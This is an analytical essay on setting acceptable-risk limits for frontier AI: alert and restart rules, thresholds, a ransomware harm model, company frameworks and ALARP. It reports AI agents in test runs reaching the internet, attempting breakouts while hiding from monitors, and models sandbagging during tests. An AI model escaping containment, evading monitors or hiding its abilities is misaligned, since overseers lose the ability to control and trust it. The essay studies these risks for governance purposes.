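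Another difficulty with this kind of rule is that developers learn how dangerous a model is by testing it, and the tests may involve switching off safeguards. If the results trigger the stronger protection, it arrives too late for the tests. The operator should therefore assume the higher level until the results show otherwise.

OpenAI now has a clearer rule for individual alerts. Staff who receive a severe alert should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. This puts the burden of proof on those who want to continue, as ALARP puts it on a company that refuses a safety measure. Assuming the rule applied to the September run, it would have required staff to stop the run about 45 minutes after the model reached the internet, about two hours before it actually ended. Even 30 minutes may be too long, since the agents in July exchanged an average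 of about seven messages a minute.

Restarting should require an equally clear test. On 7 July, OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests after blocking the weaknesses it knew about, and agents reached the internet again the next day. In August, it began approving each piece of work separately, which is slower but avoids assuming that one repair makes everything safe. Before the October restart, its agents tried to break out of the repaired systems. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, OpenAI said these attempts had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from the monitors. That statement does not establish how much effort a non-trivial route would take.

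The case for case-by-case judgement is stronger for stopping work than for restarting it. Nobody had a rule for 1,200 agents sharing a message board, and a badly chosen trigger might stop safe work or miss a new danger, which are good reasons to let staff stop work for causes that no rule covers. By the time of a restart, the company knows what went wrong and is under commercial pressure to resume. OpenAI says that pausing put it at a competitive disadvantage and that it did not know whether other developers applied comparable standards.

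Around 1 December, OpenAI's leaders proposed shared limits for the industry. A company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards each time its models were about to cross a set level of ability, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). By then, Anthropic had delayed the initial training of new advanced models by six weeks, but said the decision was unrelated to any safety incidents.

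OpenAI would base the levels partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity figures are hard to compare between companies and do not reflect improvements from step-by-step reasoning. A model could therefore become much better at hacking without crossing the next limit. Outsiders also cannot verify OpenAI's published figures, because those come from its internal code.

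## How is acceptable risk set for misuse and loss of control of AI models?

Around 1 December, OpenAI's leaders proposed industry limits that would apply when a model reaches a set level of ability. Most developers' own rules on misuse and loss of control also require extra safeguards when a model has a dangerous ability. These rules don't specify how many deaths or how much damage the company is willing to risk. Researchers have started to estimate the harm directly, but their results are still too uncertain to determine whether a developer may release a model.

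### Capability thresholds and risk thresholds

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) distinguishes capability thresholds from risk thresholds. A capability threshold is an ability that makes a model too dangerous to use without further safeguards, such as breaking into a well-defended network without human help. A risk threshold is a limit on the likelihood and severity of harm. For example, a developer might promise that its model will not raise the yearly probability of a cyberattack causing $1 billion in damage by more than one percentage point.

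Testers can measure a model's abilities in a laboratory, but to estimate the probability of an attack, they also need to know how many criminals would use the model, whether those criminals could get past its filters, and how well the victims would defend themselves. These conditions can change the risk a great deal. For example, a model is more dangerous if anyone can download its weights than if only a hundred vetted companies can use it.

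Koessler and colleagues consider risk thresholds better in principle, since they concern the harm that people want to prevent. But estimates of AI risk are still unreliable, and a company that has to meet a numerical limit has an incentive to produce low estimates. Whoever sets the limit also has to decide how to weigh harm against benefits, how much safeguards may cost and how to treat uncertainty.

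Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend using both risk thresholds and capability thresholds. A company would first set a risk threshold, then work out which abilities could push the risk above it. Those abilities would become the capability thresholds on which the company bases most of its decisions. Koessler and colleagues think regulators should eventually define the acceptable risk, because regulators have the most legitimacy to do so.

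Companies have mostly skipped the first step. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, 16 of them promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk, but they could define these by capabilities, risk estimates or safeguards. Koessler and colleagues found that companies did not appear to have clear limits on likelihood and severity. A capability threshold with no risk threshold behind it may be strict enough, but nobody can check whether it is, just as nobody can check a safety integrity level that an engineer picked without a target for the technician's risk.

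Some laws use a simpler measure, the amount of computation used in training. The EU AI Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Koessler and colleagues would use such thresholds only to pick out models that need a closer look, because training computation is a poor guide to danger.

### A worked model of ransomware

The most detailed attempt to calculate the harm concerns cybercrime. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) models nine different attacks, from amateurs' phishing emails to espionage by a state. Its classes of attacker come from RAND's work on securing model weights. Each model multiplies together the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the probability that an attempt succeeds, and the damage if it does.

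One of the nine covers criminal groups of about ten people who break into firms with 75 to 250 employees. They copy the firm's data, encrypt its computers and demand a ransom. Murray and colleagues first estimated the baseline, which is the harm these groups would do if AI gave them no real help:

| Factor | Best estimate | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 10 | 1 to 40 |
| Attempts per group per year | 200 | 75 to 500 |
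| Probability of success | 6.4 per cent | Estimated separately for each step |
| Average ransom per successful attack | $165,000 | $50,000 to $400,000 |
| Recovery cost per successful attack | $650,000 | $300,000 to $1.5 million |

With the damage rounded to $0.8 million, the yearly total is:

10 × 200 × 0.064 × $0.8 million ≈ $102 million

Much of this rests on thin evidence. To estimate the number of groups, Murray and colleagues started from about 700 ransomware "affiliates", who carry out attacks with software from a larger criminal operation. They assumed that 200 of these were groups of the right size, that 40 per cent of the groups attacked medium-sized firms, and that 40 per cent of those both stole and encrypted data. About 29 per cent of ransomware attacks begin with a software vulnerability, and applying that share left roughly ten groups. Three methods of estimating the number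 of attempts gave 150, 350 and 400 a year. Murray and colleagues chose 200, giving most weight to how much work ten people could do.

They multiplied the probabilities of the steps to get the attack's probability of success, as at an AND gate in a fault tree. The steps come from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods. For example, an intruder has an estimated 65 per cent chance of getting from the first computer to the rest of the network, a 90 per cent chance of collecting the data and an 80 per cent chance of encrypting the files. Help with the hardest steps therefore increases the chance of success most. Raising a step from 90 to 100 per cent makes the attack only 11 per cent more likely to succeed, while raising one from 30 to 60 per cent doubles its chances.

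### Adding AI to the calculation

Murray and colleagues then asked cybersecurity experts how each factor would change if the criminals had an AI model that could solve particular test problems from Cybench, a set of 40 hacking puzzles, and BountyBench, a set of 40 real vulnerabilities. Nine of the 43 experts they invited took part. Each gave a best guess, a range and a level of confidence, discussed the results with the others, and revised their figures.

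This took so much work that the nine experts covered only the ransomware model. For all nine models, the researchers also had Claude Sonnet 4.5 make estimates while playing five different experts, and one human expert checked the results. The simulated experts gave these yearly totals for the ransomware groups:

| AI available to the criminals | Low estimate (5th percentile) | Most likely value | High estimate (95th percentile) |
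|---|---|---|---|
| The best models of October 2025 | $8.8 million | $103 million | $1.75 billion |
| A model that reliably solves both test sets | $30 million | $196 million | $2.9 billion |

In the first row, the high estimate is about 200 times the low one. The most likely value is almost the same as the $102 million baseline, but this does not mean that AI made no difference, because the baseline is a product of best guesses, while the most likely values in the table are the peaks of very lopsided distributions. Murray and colleagues compare averages instead, and find that the AI of late 2025 increased the expected harm in seven of the nine scenarios.

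The other two, state espionage and ransomware against large firms, showed a decrease. The simulated experts' responses stated that AI tools might mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. The responses also gave narrower ranges than the baseline, which lowered the averages, so the decrease may be partly an artefact of the method. Human experts expected much larger increases than the simulated experts predicted, in some cases more than ten times larger.

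The models also assume that criminals have unrestricted use of the AI and that defenders do not improve their protection, both of which raise the estimated harm. The researchers counted only financial losses, which lowers the estimate because an attack on a hospital could also kill patients. Their experts may also have underestimated rare disasters. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact figures.

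The calculation is still useful because it shows where people disagree. Someone who thinks $102 million is far too low can point to the number of groups or the success rate, and others can look for better data. The researchers linked the factors in a Bayesian network, a diagram of probabilities that lets them update the total when a model gets a new test score. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) also recommends Bayesian networks for setting risk limits.

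### From extra harm to a limit

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar calculation to compare companies' thresholds. It subtracts the baseline from the harm with AI, then adjusts the difference for how widely the developer releases the model. This adjustment, called an exposure scalar, is 1 for a model the public can use through the developer's servers. It is lower if only vetted customers have access, and it can be higher if anyone can download the weights and remove the safeguards.

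Suppose that a new model would double the number of ransomware groups and raise their success rate from 6.4 to 9.6 per cent. The yearly harm would triple from $102 million to about $307 million, an increase of $205 million. With an invented exposure scalar of 0.2 for vetted customers and 1.5 for published weights, the result depends heavily on the release:

| Release | Calculation | Extra harm per year |
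|---|---|---|
| Vetted customers only | $205 million × 0.2 | $41 million |
| Public access through the developer's servers | $205 million × 1 | $205 million |
| Published weights | $205 million × 1.5 | $308 million |

A developer with a limit of $100 million a year could release this model to vetted customers but not to the public. A capability threshold alone would give the same result in all three cases. The scalar is also the weakest part of the calculation, because little evidence exists on how well access controls work. Anterola and colleagues call all their cyber parameters illustrative.

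If the limit is a percentage increase, the amount of harm it allows also depends on the baseline. Anterola and colleagues use an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90 per cent confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. People who complained to the FBI in 2024 reported losses of $16.6 billion. An increase of 0.1 per cent would be $500 million on the first figure and $16.6 million on the second. A company free to choose its baseline could therefore make the same percentage limit about thirty times looser.

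### Harm figures in California and New York

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act define catastrophic risk partly by the scale of harm. According to Anterola and colleagues, the definitions cover a risk of materially contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in damage. HSE's criterion for major industrial sites also uses 50 deaths, but adds a frequency of 1 in 5,000 a year. The state definitions establish which disasters developers must consider, but include no comparable limit on how likely those disasters can be.

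Counting damage by incident also leaves out harm that builds up from many small crimes. If AI increased the ransomware losses in the example twentyfold, they would exceed $2 billion a year, from about 2,560 attacks costing some $800,000 each. A limit on yearly harm would cover this increase, but California's statutory definition would not because it counts the property damage from a single incident.

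California relies mainly on disclosure. Large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, including the risk from models they use internally. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) reports that a company can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, though it is unclear what would count as a violation. This encourages companies to keep their promises but also to make them vague. New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026).

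### The acceptance rules in the EU Code of Practice

The EU's rules on accepting risk are more detailed. They appear in the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code that developers can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act. The chapter applies to models with systemic risk. The independent experts who led the drafting assumed that it would cover only about 5 to 15 companies.

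Commitment 4 requires a developer to divide each systemic risk into measurable tiers. The developer must define them by what a model can do, though it may add other measures, such as estimates of risk. At least one tier must be higher than the model has reached, so that the developer has decided in advance what to do if the model improves. If tiers do not suit a less familiar risk, the developer may use another kind of criterion, but it must use tiers for the four risks the Code singles out: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation.

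The developer must also explain why its tiers keep each risk, and all the risks combined, at an acceptable level. It must include a safety margin in case the model becomes more capable after the tests, the tests fail to bring out its full ability, or people get around the safeguards.

The Code gives no formula for the margin. Suppose a developer's highest safe tier ends where a model can solve 50 per cent of a set of hacking tasks. If earlier tests have underestimated a model's ability by up to 10 percentage points, and better tools could add another 5 after release, the developer might treat the limit as 35 per cent. A model that scored 40 per cent would then require stronger safeguards, even though its score is below 50 per cent.

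A signatory may continue to develop, sell or use a model only if it has found the risks acceptable. If it has not, or if it can foresee that the risks will soon become unacceptable, it must take measures such as restricting or withdrawing the model, improve the safeguards and repeat the assessment. The signatory must also give the EU's AI Office an unredacted copy of its framework and, before selling the model, a report justifying its decision.

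The Code's procedure is closer to the criteria in older industries than a promise to "consider" risks, because the developer has to set the limit first and stop if it cannot meet it. But the developer still chooses the tiers and may express the risk in words such as "moderate" or "critical", so two companies could set very different limits and both follow the procedure. Whether the Code prevents dangerous releases will therefore depend largely on how willing the AI Office is to reject a weak justification.

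### Three developers' thresholds

Anterola and colleagues compared the cyber thresholds of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI in July 2026. The table paraphrases the wording of the versions they examined:

| Framework | Threshold for cyberattacks | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, February 2026 | None | None |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | The model gives enough help with high-impact attacks to add expected harm on a severe scale | Harm compared with a world without generative AI |
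| OpenAI "High", April 2025 | The model can automate attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or find and exploit useful vulnerabilities | Ability |
| OpenAI "Critical", April 2025 | Without human help, the model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems, or carry out new kinds of attack from a general goal | Ability |

Google DeepMind's threshold and OpenAI's "High" level describe roughly the same danger, but a model could cross one and not the other. A model that can automate attacks on ordinary companies would meet OpenAI's definition because of that ability. Google DeepMind might conclude that the same model adds little harm if criminals can already automate such attacks cheaply with other tools. Google DeepMind's wording is closer to a risk threshold, but "severe scale" has no number, so an outsider would have trouble checking the conclusion. Neither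 of the other companies has an equivalent of OpenAI's "Critical" level.

Anthropic's previous framework mentioned cyberattacks but said the right threshold and safeguards were not yet clear. The February revision dropped the category without settling the question. Anthropic still tests its models for hacking ability, but the framework no longer links the results to required safeguards. Outsiders therefore have no published trigger by which to judge the company's protection, though this does not show that the protection is worse than its competitors'.

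The revision also narrowed Anthropic's promise to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. The company would now pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). Anthropic describes safety as a collective action problem, in which a less careful company may take the lead if a careful one stops. That is a serious argument, but any developer that is not clearly ahead could use it to keep going. The EU Code's duty not to proceed has no exception for a company that is behind its rivals.

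### How twelve frameworks scored

Stelling and colleagues assessed the frameworks of twelve developers against 65 criteria taken from risk management in AI and in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They published a score for each company on each criterion, with their reasons, supporting quotations and suggestions for improvement. Anthropic scored highest overall, at 34 per cent, and Cohere lowest, at 8 per cent.

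| Area | Median score | Score for matching the best company on every criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16 per cent | 47 per cent |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17 per cent | 39 per cent |
| Reducing risks | 21 per cent | 54 per cent |
| Governance | 20 per cent | 75 per cent |
| Overall | 18 per cent | 54 per cent |

A company could score three times the median by adopting the best practices its competitors already use. The gap is widest in governance, where companies can borrow from other industries. For example, only Anthropic described in detail a role similar to a chief risk officer, and seven of the twelve companies scored zero for internal audit.

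Every company scored below 25 per cent for defining how much risk it would tolerate. Many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions. Most also left themselves free to decide later, saying only that they "may consider" important steps such as pausing development. Stelling and colleagues accept that this flexibility may be practical while the science is uncertain, but it makes it hard to tell whether a company has broken its promise.

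The scores measure companies' written commitments, and companies may do more or less than they promise. The assessors mainly checked whether a commitment was present rather than how good it was, and another team might have scored the same passages differently. Three of the assessors, Campos, Papadatos and Murray, had also helped write the benchmark. Someone who thinks numerical risk limits are premature would give less weight to the criteria that require them. Even so, the low scores for risk tolerance agree with what Koessler and colleagues had found a year earlier.

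The results are also a year old. Anthropic's score predates the February 2026 revision of its framework, and OpenAI published new rules in November 2026 on deploying models internally and externally. Newer frameworks are not necessarily stricter, since Stelling and colleagues had already found that some earlier revisions weakened commitments without a clear explanation.

### Marginal risk and the moving baseline

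Marginal risk is the risk that a model adds to a chosen baseline. OpenAI's framework uses it to take the behaviour of other developers into account. This is sensible for a single decision, because if criminals can already download an equally capable model, withholding a new one protects hardly anyone and deprives honest users of its benefits. The EU Code makes a similar allowance for security and exempts a model from its rules against theft if the model is less capable than one whose weights are already public.

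The difficulty is that each release can become part of the baseline for the next. Suppose that every company follows a rule that a new model may add no more than 5 per cent to the existing risk. After ten releases, the total could be:

1.05¹⁰ ≈ 1.63

The risk would have risen by 63 per cent without any company breaking the rule. Stelling and colleagues warn that measuring risk against competitors could weaken standards across the industry. Ziosi and colleagues worry more generally that some new AI safety practices may undermine established risk management, and a baseline that rises with each release seems to be an example. HSE's limit for workers, by contrast, does not rise when other workplaces become more dangerous.

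Murray and colleagues avoid the moving baseline by comparing every model with a world in which AI gives attackers no real help. Their method would show the whole 63 per cent increase, but no single developer caused it, so someone would have to decide how much risk each may add. Aviation regulators solved a similar problem by dividing the allowed risk among about 100 possible aircraft failures. An AI regulator could divide a total among developers, but it would first need an estimate of the total that the companies accept.

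Google DeepMind's framework acknowledges that its measures will protect society only if other organisations provide similar protection. Anterola and colleagues propose common minimum thresholds, which companies could make stricter but not weaker. This would remove some of the advantage of having a weak standard, but it would do less about models from developers who ignore the minimum or models whose weights are already public.

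### Adding up different risks

The EU Code requires developers to judge the overall risk of a model as well as each separate risk. This matters because small risks add up. If cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and manipulation each had an independent 1 per cent chance of causing a disaster in a year, the chance of at least one disaster would be nearly 4 per cent.

Real estimates are harder to combine because they use different units. The ransomware model measures losses in dollars, while an attack with a biological weapon would mainly kill people. The California and New York definitions use 50 deaths or serious injuries and $1 billion as alternative thresholds, which works out at $20 million per casualty, whereas HSE values preventing a death at about £2.3 million. The legislators probably did not intend their figures as an exchange rate, but a developer that wants a single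 total has to choose one, and its choice could determine which risk looks most urgent.

For biological weapons, Anterola and colleagues found too little evidence to propose a number. Because this risk may be among the worst, a total that left it out would be misleading. Until the evidence improves, a developer can avoid false precision by setting a separate limit for each kind of harm and not letting a low result for one offset a high result for another. The developer would still have to consider events that involve several kinds of harm, such as a cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

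### Loss of control

The ransomware formula is hard to apply to loss of control. Researchers can count criminal groups and estimate how often they attack, but for an AI system that resists correction, there is no comparable population of attackers and no record of earlier catastrophes. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), the companion to the cybercrime study, is meant to cover loss of control eventually but has been tested mainly on cyberattacks.

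A capability threshold is easier to state but can be hard to test. A person who misuses a model has no influence over the test of its abilities, but in a test for loss of control, the model itself may hide what it can do, which researchers call sandbagging. A low score could therefore mean either that the model lacks the ability or that it is hiding it. Stelling and colleagues found that companies' safeguards against loss of control were far less developed than those for other risks, and that the companies' frameworks typically described research still to be done.

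Anterola and colleagues suggest an indirect threshold based on AI systems that do AI research. Such systems could worsen several dangers, including loss of control, but are not tied to one kind of harm. The developer would measure the rate of AI progress, establish the normal trend and check whether a new model departs from it. All three companies' existing thresholds for automated research could fit this approach.

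A threshold based on the pace of AI research would give early warning that safeguards may soon be out of date. It would not measure how likely people are to lose control of a model, and progress could speed up for a harmless reason, such as a better chip. The threshold would also give no warning if a model became difficult to control without speeding up research, which is a worse error than a false alarm.

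### Models that the public never sees

A company may use its most capable model internally for months before releasing it, or never release it. The research model responsible for most of the activity in the Hugging Face breach was never meant for customers. Yet many safeguards take effect at release. The EU Code requires continuous but lighter testing during development, while the full assessment and the report to the AI Office are due before the model goes on the market.

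Limiting a model to internal use can reduce the risk of misuse, because the company knows its users and can watch them closely. It does less to prevent loss of control, because a model that helps write software or train its successor may have more access inside the company than any customer would get. Outside researchers also cannot test a model they do not know about. California's requirement to cover internal use in a published framework helps, but a general framework need not reveal which models the company is using or how capable they are.

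Developers have good reasons to keep some details private, such as protecting model weights and trade secrets, but they could still report them to a regulator in confidence. Applying a capability threshold at the start of internal use instead of at release would remove the incentive to delay an announcement while using the model at full strength.

### Checking who rents the computers

A developer's thresholds do not bind someone who runs a stolen or freely downloadable model on rented chips. The cloud provider may be the only legitimate company that deals with that user. It can check a customer's identity, payment details and stated purpose, much as a bank does before opening an account. It can also monitor for unusual use and close the account if it finds an attack.

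American attempts to require such checks have had little success. In January 2024, the US Department of Commerce proposed that cloud companies verify the identity of foreign customers and report those training large AI models that could be used for malicious hacking. A year later the department had not issued a final rule, so the requirements were not binding. President Trump then revoked the 2023 executive order behind the reporting requirement. In California, SB 1047 would have required operators of large computing clusters to identify customers who rented enough computing power to train a very capable model, but the governor vetoed it in September 2024. SB 53, which followed, places its duties on developers. The EU Code also applies to model providers, not to companies that only rent out chips.

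Checks that apply only to very large orders would miss most criminals. If an AI chip has a peak speed of 10¹⁵ operations a second and runs at 40 per cent of that in practice, 10,000 chips would take about a month to reach the AI Act's figure of 10²⁵ operations. A ransomware group that only wants to run a finished model might need a handful of chips. Murray and colleagues estimate that such a group spends only thousands of dollars a month on hardware and software, so it would hardly stand out among a cloud company's ordinary customers.

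Checking every small customer would catch more misuse, but it would burden students and start-ups, and criminals can get around the checks with stolen identities. Closer monitoring conflicts with the privacy that honest customers want. If confidential computing hides a customer's data, the cloud provider has to rely on signs such as network traffic and complaints from victims. A reasonable compromise would be a basic identity check for everyone who rents advanced chips and a closer review of large or suspicious orders. At a site with several layers of tenants, the contracts would also have to specify who makes these checks, since the building's operator may never learn who is using the computers.

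## Can the risk of an AI catastrophe be shown to be as low as reasonably practicable?

British regulators require chemical works and nuclear power stations to keep their risks as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). Some safety engineers want AI developers to apply the same rule to catastrophes, the worst of which would be human extinction. Nobody knows how likely such a catastrophe is, and the harm would be so large that ordinary cost-benefit analysis gives extreme answers. A developer may be able to show that a particular safeguard is worth adding, but showing that it has added enough safeguards is much harder.

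### The case for ALARP

In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) describe a problem with calculating risk as probability times severity. If a model has even a negligible chance of ending humanity, the severity seems infinite, and so does the risk, so a developer could never justify using a powerful model, however well protected. They suggest instead requiring that the risk be as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). Whoever is responsible for the risk could then deploy the model once reducing the risk further would take effort grossly disproportionate to the improvement.

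The "as low as reasonably practicable" standard gives developers a way to make decisions about risks they cannot eliminate. For example, Feakins and colleagues point out that developers cannot remove everything relevant to chemical or biological weapons from their training data, because there is too much data to check. Developers can train the model to refuse dangerous requests and add further safeguards, but some risk will remain. The developer would document what it had done to reduce the risk, and a named person or body would decide whether to accept what remained.

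ALARP also puts the burden of proof on the developer, so critics would not have to prove a model dangerous before the developer had to act.

*A Hazard Analysis Framework for Code Synthesis Large Language Models* (2022) recommended the "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP) principle for choosing safeguards for models that write software. *Acceptable risks in Europe's proposed AI Act* (2023) recommended it for high-risk AI systems, as a compromise between two draft wordings of the law. The European Commission wanted companies to reduce risks "as far as possible", which, according to the article, would let a vaguely defined "state of the art" determine how much risk society had to bear.

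For extinction, however, ALARP does not solve the problem of infinite severity. If the harm is infinite, any reduction in its probability is worth an infinite amount, so no cost can be grossly disproportionate. Before ALARP can be applied, someone has to put a finite value on the catastrophe or set a limit on how often it may happen. British safety figures can be used to try both approaches.

### How rare would extinction have to be?

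HSE's limit for a major industrial site, 1 in 5,000 a year for an accident that kills 50 or more people, gives a starting point. Extending it along an F-N line with a slope of −1 to 8 billion deaths, roughly everyone alive, gives:

1/5,000 × 50/8,000,000,000 = 1 in 800 billion a year

With a slope of −2, an accident with ten times as many deaths must be a hundred times rarer, not just ten:

| Deaths | Limit at a slope of −1 | Limit at a slope of −2 |
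|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 in 5,000 a year | 1 in 5,000 a year |
| 5,000 | 1 in 500,000 a year | 1 in 50 million a year |
| 5 million | 1 in 500 million a year | 1 in 50 trillion a year |
| 8 billion | 1 in 800 billion a year | 1 in 128 billion billion a year |

The choice of slope is a value judgement. The steeper slope gives large accidents extra weight, which HSE prefers not to build into a formula for chemical sites. But extinction differs from even the worst chemical explosion because nobody would survive to recover and there would be no later generations.

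Neither figure is an official limit, because the calculation extrapolates the criterion to an accident 160 million times larger than the one it describes. But the calculation shows that a risk can meet a limit for individuals and still far exceed one for accidents that kill many people. If the chance of extinction is one in a million a year, each person's risk of dying that way is also one in a million a year, which is HSE's boundary for a broadly acceptable risk. Yet the expected number of deaths is 8,000 a year, and the risk is 800,000 times the extrapolated limit.

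Nobody could verify that a developer met a limit of 1 in 800 billion. To have 95 per cent confidence from experience alone, observers would need about 2.4 trillion years without a catastrophe. A single catastrophe would also kill everyone who could record it. Humanity's survival so far is also weak evidence, because nobody would be alive to observe the alternative.

The developer could instead try to calculate the risk from its safeguards. Suppose an AI system makes one dangerous attempt a year and four independent safeguards each fail once in 1,000 attempts. The chance that all four fail is one in a trillion, which would meet the limit. But if there is also a one-in-a-million chance that a single flaw defeats all four, such as the system's ability to deceive every monitor, the total risk is about one in a million.

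The analysis may also be wrong. If there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that it contains a serious mistake, and the true risk in that case is 1 in a million a year, this possibility alone adds a risk of 1 in 10 billion a year, which is 80 times the limit. No analyst of a new technology could credibly claim an error rate low enough to bring this added risk within the limit.

### What would a small reduction be worth?

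The second calculation values each life at £2 million. This is an assumption, slightly below the £2,264,000 that HSE uses for a fatal injury. A measure that reduces the chance of extinction by one in a million is then worth:

8,000,000,000 × £2,000,000 × 1/1,000,000 = £16 billion

That is £2 for every person alive, before any disproportion factor. At a factor of 10, the highest suggested in HSE's withdrawn guidance for chemical sites, the developer would have to pay up to £160 billion.

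The value per life is open to dispute. It is based on what people in Britain would pay for small reductions in risk, and people in poorer countries would pay less because they have less money. That is a bad reason to value their lives less, but even at a tenth of the British value, the result is £1.6 billion. Counting future generations would raise that figure, perhaps enormously.

On these figures, a £1 billion measure is worth the cost if it reduces the chance of extinction by 1 in 16 million. With a disproportion factor of 10, a reduction of 1 in 160 million is enough. Nobody can measure such a small change, so the developer could hardly prove that the measure achieved less. Because the developer has the burden of proof, it would have to adopt almost any measure that might plausibly work.

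One way to reduce the risk is not to operate the model at all. If shutting it down would cost £100 billion a year, then at a disproportion factor of 10 the developer would have to shut it down if it added more than about 1 in 1.6 million to the yearly chance of extinction. No developer can currently show that its model adds less. The case for a shutdown is weaker if another company would run an equally dangerous model anyway, because the shutdown would then prevent less of the risk.

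However, a cost comparison cannot justify an intolerable risk. A developer that accepted the limit of 1 in 800 billion could never show that its risk was within that limit, so it could never use ALARP to justify operating.

A regulator could choose a looser limit, such as one in a million, but would have to explain why that risk of extinction was tolerable. HSE believes that society regards some risks as unacceptable because the consequences are "too extreme, however small the likelihood". Whether extinction belongs in this category is a political and moral judgement that a cost comparison cannot settle.

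### Unknown probabilities and missing good practice

Ziosi and colleagues consider cost-benefit analysis poorly suited to safety decisions with this much uncertainty, partly because it struggles with harms that are hard to quantify. Defenders of ALARP can reply that a decision about one safeguard often needs less precision than an estimate of the total risk. Suppose that a safeguard costs £1 billion a year and would halve the chance of extinction:

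| Yearly chance without the safeguard | Value of halving it |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | £80 trillion |
| 1 in 10,000 | £800 billion |
| 1 in 1 million | £8 billion |
| 1 in 100 million | £80 million |

People who believe any of the first three figures should agree to buy the safeguard, even though their estimates differ by up to a factor of 10,000. Someone who believes the last figure could refuse it, even at a disproportion factor of 10. Ziosi and colleagues describe a more formal version of this approach, called robust decision making, which tests each option against many possible futures instead of relying on one forecast. Planners use it for climate and disaster risks, but its suitability for frontier AI is largely untested.

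The weak point is the assumption that the safeguard halves the risk. The stakes are so high that claiming a one-in-a-billion reduction in the chance of extinction could appear to justify spending £16 million on a useless device. Developers should therefore require a credible explanation of how a measure would work and, where possible, test results. They also have to check for side effects. HSE gives the example of banning a solvent, which may lead companies to use a more hazardous one. Similarly, isolating a model's weights can slow safety research.

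When the likelihood of an event is highly uncertain, HSE assumes that the event will happen and focuses on its consequences. It does not treat a lack of evidence of risk as proof of safety, though it gives some weight to thorough searches that repeatedly find nothing. An AI developer could claim some credit for such searches, but less than a chemical company could, because a model may hide its abilities during a test.

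Developers also lack established good practice to follow. Feakins and colleagues say that one of the most significant challenges for advanced AI is the absence of regulations and standards from which to derive safety requirements. For new hazards, HSE looks for good practice in comparable circumstances. An AI developer could, for example, adopt the independent emergency stop used in industrial plants, or the rule that two people must authorise a dangerous operation.

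If no available measure makes a risk tolerable, HSE considers a ban. Such bans are rare. One example is 2-naphthylamine, a chemical that Britain banned in 1967 because it causes cancer and is very difficult to contain. A regulator that took the same view of the most capable AI models could justify a ban by showing that nobody could be confident of controlling them, without knowing the exact probability of a catastrophe.

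### Competitors, consent and lost benefits

HSE takes good practice mainly from legislation, official codes and recognised standards, rather than from what companies already do. If companies could treat a measure as impracticable simply because no competitor had adopted it, ALARP would be very weak in a new industry with few safeguards.

A company may also argue that if it slows down, customers will go to a less careful competitor. HSE considers a similar argument about railways, where higher fares might push some passengers into cars, which are more dangerous. It says a railway operator does not need to take this into account, because the operator has no control over people's other reasons for driving, but the government can. By the same reasoning, the effect of one developer's caution on its competitors would be a matter for the government, and the developer could not use it to justify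 leaving out a safeguard. This reasoning is weaker if the competitor is in a country with no such rule.

Most of the people who would die in a global catastrophe have never agreed to the risk, and many have no vote in the country where the developer operates. HSE partly allows for this lack of consent by setting a stricter limit for members of the public than for workers. It also accepts that the public, acting through democratic institutions, may reject a risk that experts consider well controlled. *Acceptable risks in Europe's proposed AI Act* also calls for civil society to have a say in what counts as reasonable. These measures give citizens some influence but do little for people abroad. A fixed national limit would have the same weakness, so the lack of consent abroad is more a reason for an international agreement than a reason to reject ALARP.

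Too much caution can also lead to deaths. *Is Your Model Risk ALARP?* (2025), a paper on using complex models in safety-critical engineering, warns against both excessive pessimism, which holds back useful technology, and excessive optimism, which makes disasters more likely. It recommends including the benefits in the comparison. HSE notes that electricity kills people every year but saves many more, for example by powering life-support machines.

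Suppose that an AI model's medical discoveries would save 100,000 lives a year. An extinction risk of 1 in 80,000 a year would cancel out this benefit:

8,000,000,000 × 1/80,000 = 100,000 expected deaths a year

Below that risk, the model would save more lives on average than would be lost in a catastrophe. But this comparison ignores future generations and assumes there is no safer way to make the same discoveries. If a narrow medical model could make most of those discoveries, the developer could not use the full 100,000 lives to justify a more dangerous general model.

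### Precaution, fixed limits and tiers

Under the precautionary principle, a lack of certainty is not a reason to put off preventive action. HSE considers its own framework precautionary because it requires stricter measures as uncertainty grows, especially if the harm would be irreversible. A stronger version of the principle would ban powerful models until developers had shown them to be safe. This would avoid having to estimate a probability in advance, but someone would still have to decide how much evidence was enough to lift the ban. HSE also warns of "paralysis by analysis", in which people use the need for more information as an excuse to postpone a decision. Such postponement could delay safeguards as well as products.

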